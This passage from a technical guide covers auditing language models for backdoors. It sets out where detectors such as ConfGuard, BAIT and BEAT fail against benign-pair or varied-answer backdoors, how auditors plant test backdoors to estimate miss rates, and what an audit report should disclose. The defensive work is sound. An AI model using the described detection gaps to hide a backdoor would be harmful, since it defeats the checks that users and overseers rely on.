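For a benign-pair backdoor, a second content filter on the training data adds almost nothing to the first, because both check for harmful content and the pairs contain none. ConfGuard and BAIT both rely on the backdoor having a fixed answer, so both may miss one whose answers vary. A pool search and a live monitor such as BEAT can each detect a trigger only if it appears in a request they check, but only the monitor checks the attacker's own requests, so it may detect a trigger that the pool search could not. Counting associations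 in the training data uses different evidence from all of these, so a service that has the data should also run that check.

An auditor can measure the combined miss rate by planting backdoors in copies of the base model, using harmless pairs and varied triggers. The people who run the tests shouldn't know which copies have a backdoor. If the tests together find all 20 planted backdoors, the bound for zero events puts the combined miss rate below about 14%. If they find all 100 of 100, it is below about 3%. The bound is valid here because the auditor chose the sample, but it covers only backdoors like the planted ones.

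### What an audit report should state

A report that only says "no backdoor found" doesn't tell its reader what the auditor could have found. It should include:

- **Access.** The report lists what the auditor had (training data, weights, base model or only answers) and where the base model came from. If the auditor took the uploader's word for which model is the base, it says so.
- **Triggers covered.** It describes the strings, topics and styles that the auditor tried, where in the request they put them, and how many requests they used for each. It also gives the weakest trigger that the search would probably have found.
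- **Controls.** It gives the number of clean controls and how the auditor trained them. It also gives the number of backdoors that the auditor planted to check the tests, and how many the tests found.
- **Error rates.** Each miss rate comes with the kind of backdoor on which somebody measured it, and each false positive rate with the number of clean models or examples. Abad and colleagues found that most papers don't discuss what a defence does to a clean model, so the auditor may have to measure this.
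- **What the auditor did not test.** This includes tests that they skipped for lack of access or computing time, as well as kinds of backdoor that none of their tests could detect.

For example, an auditor might report that no single token at the start of a request raised the attack success rate above 20%, and that the tests found 17 of 20 benign-pair backdoors planted in copies of the base model. That is a miss rate of 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%. The auditor would add that the planted backdoors all used words or short phrases as triggers, and that the tests did not cover writing styles used as triggers, triggers spread over several messages, or backdoors written directly into the weights.
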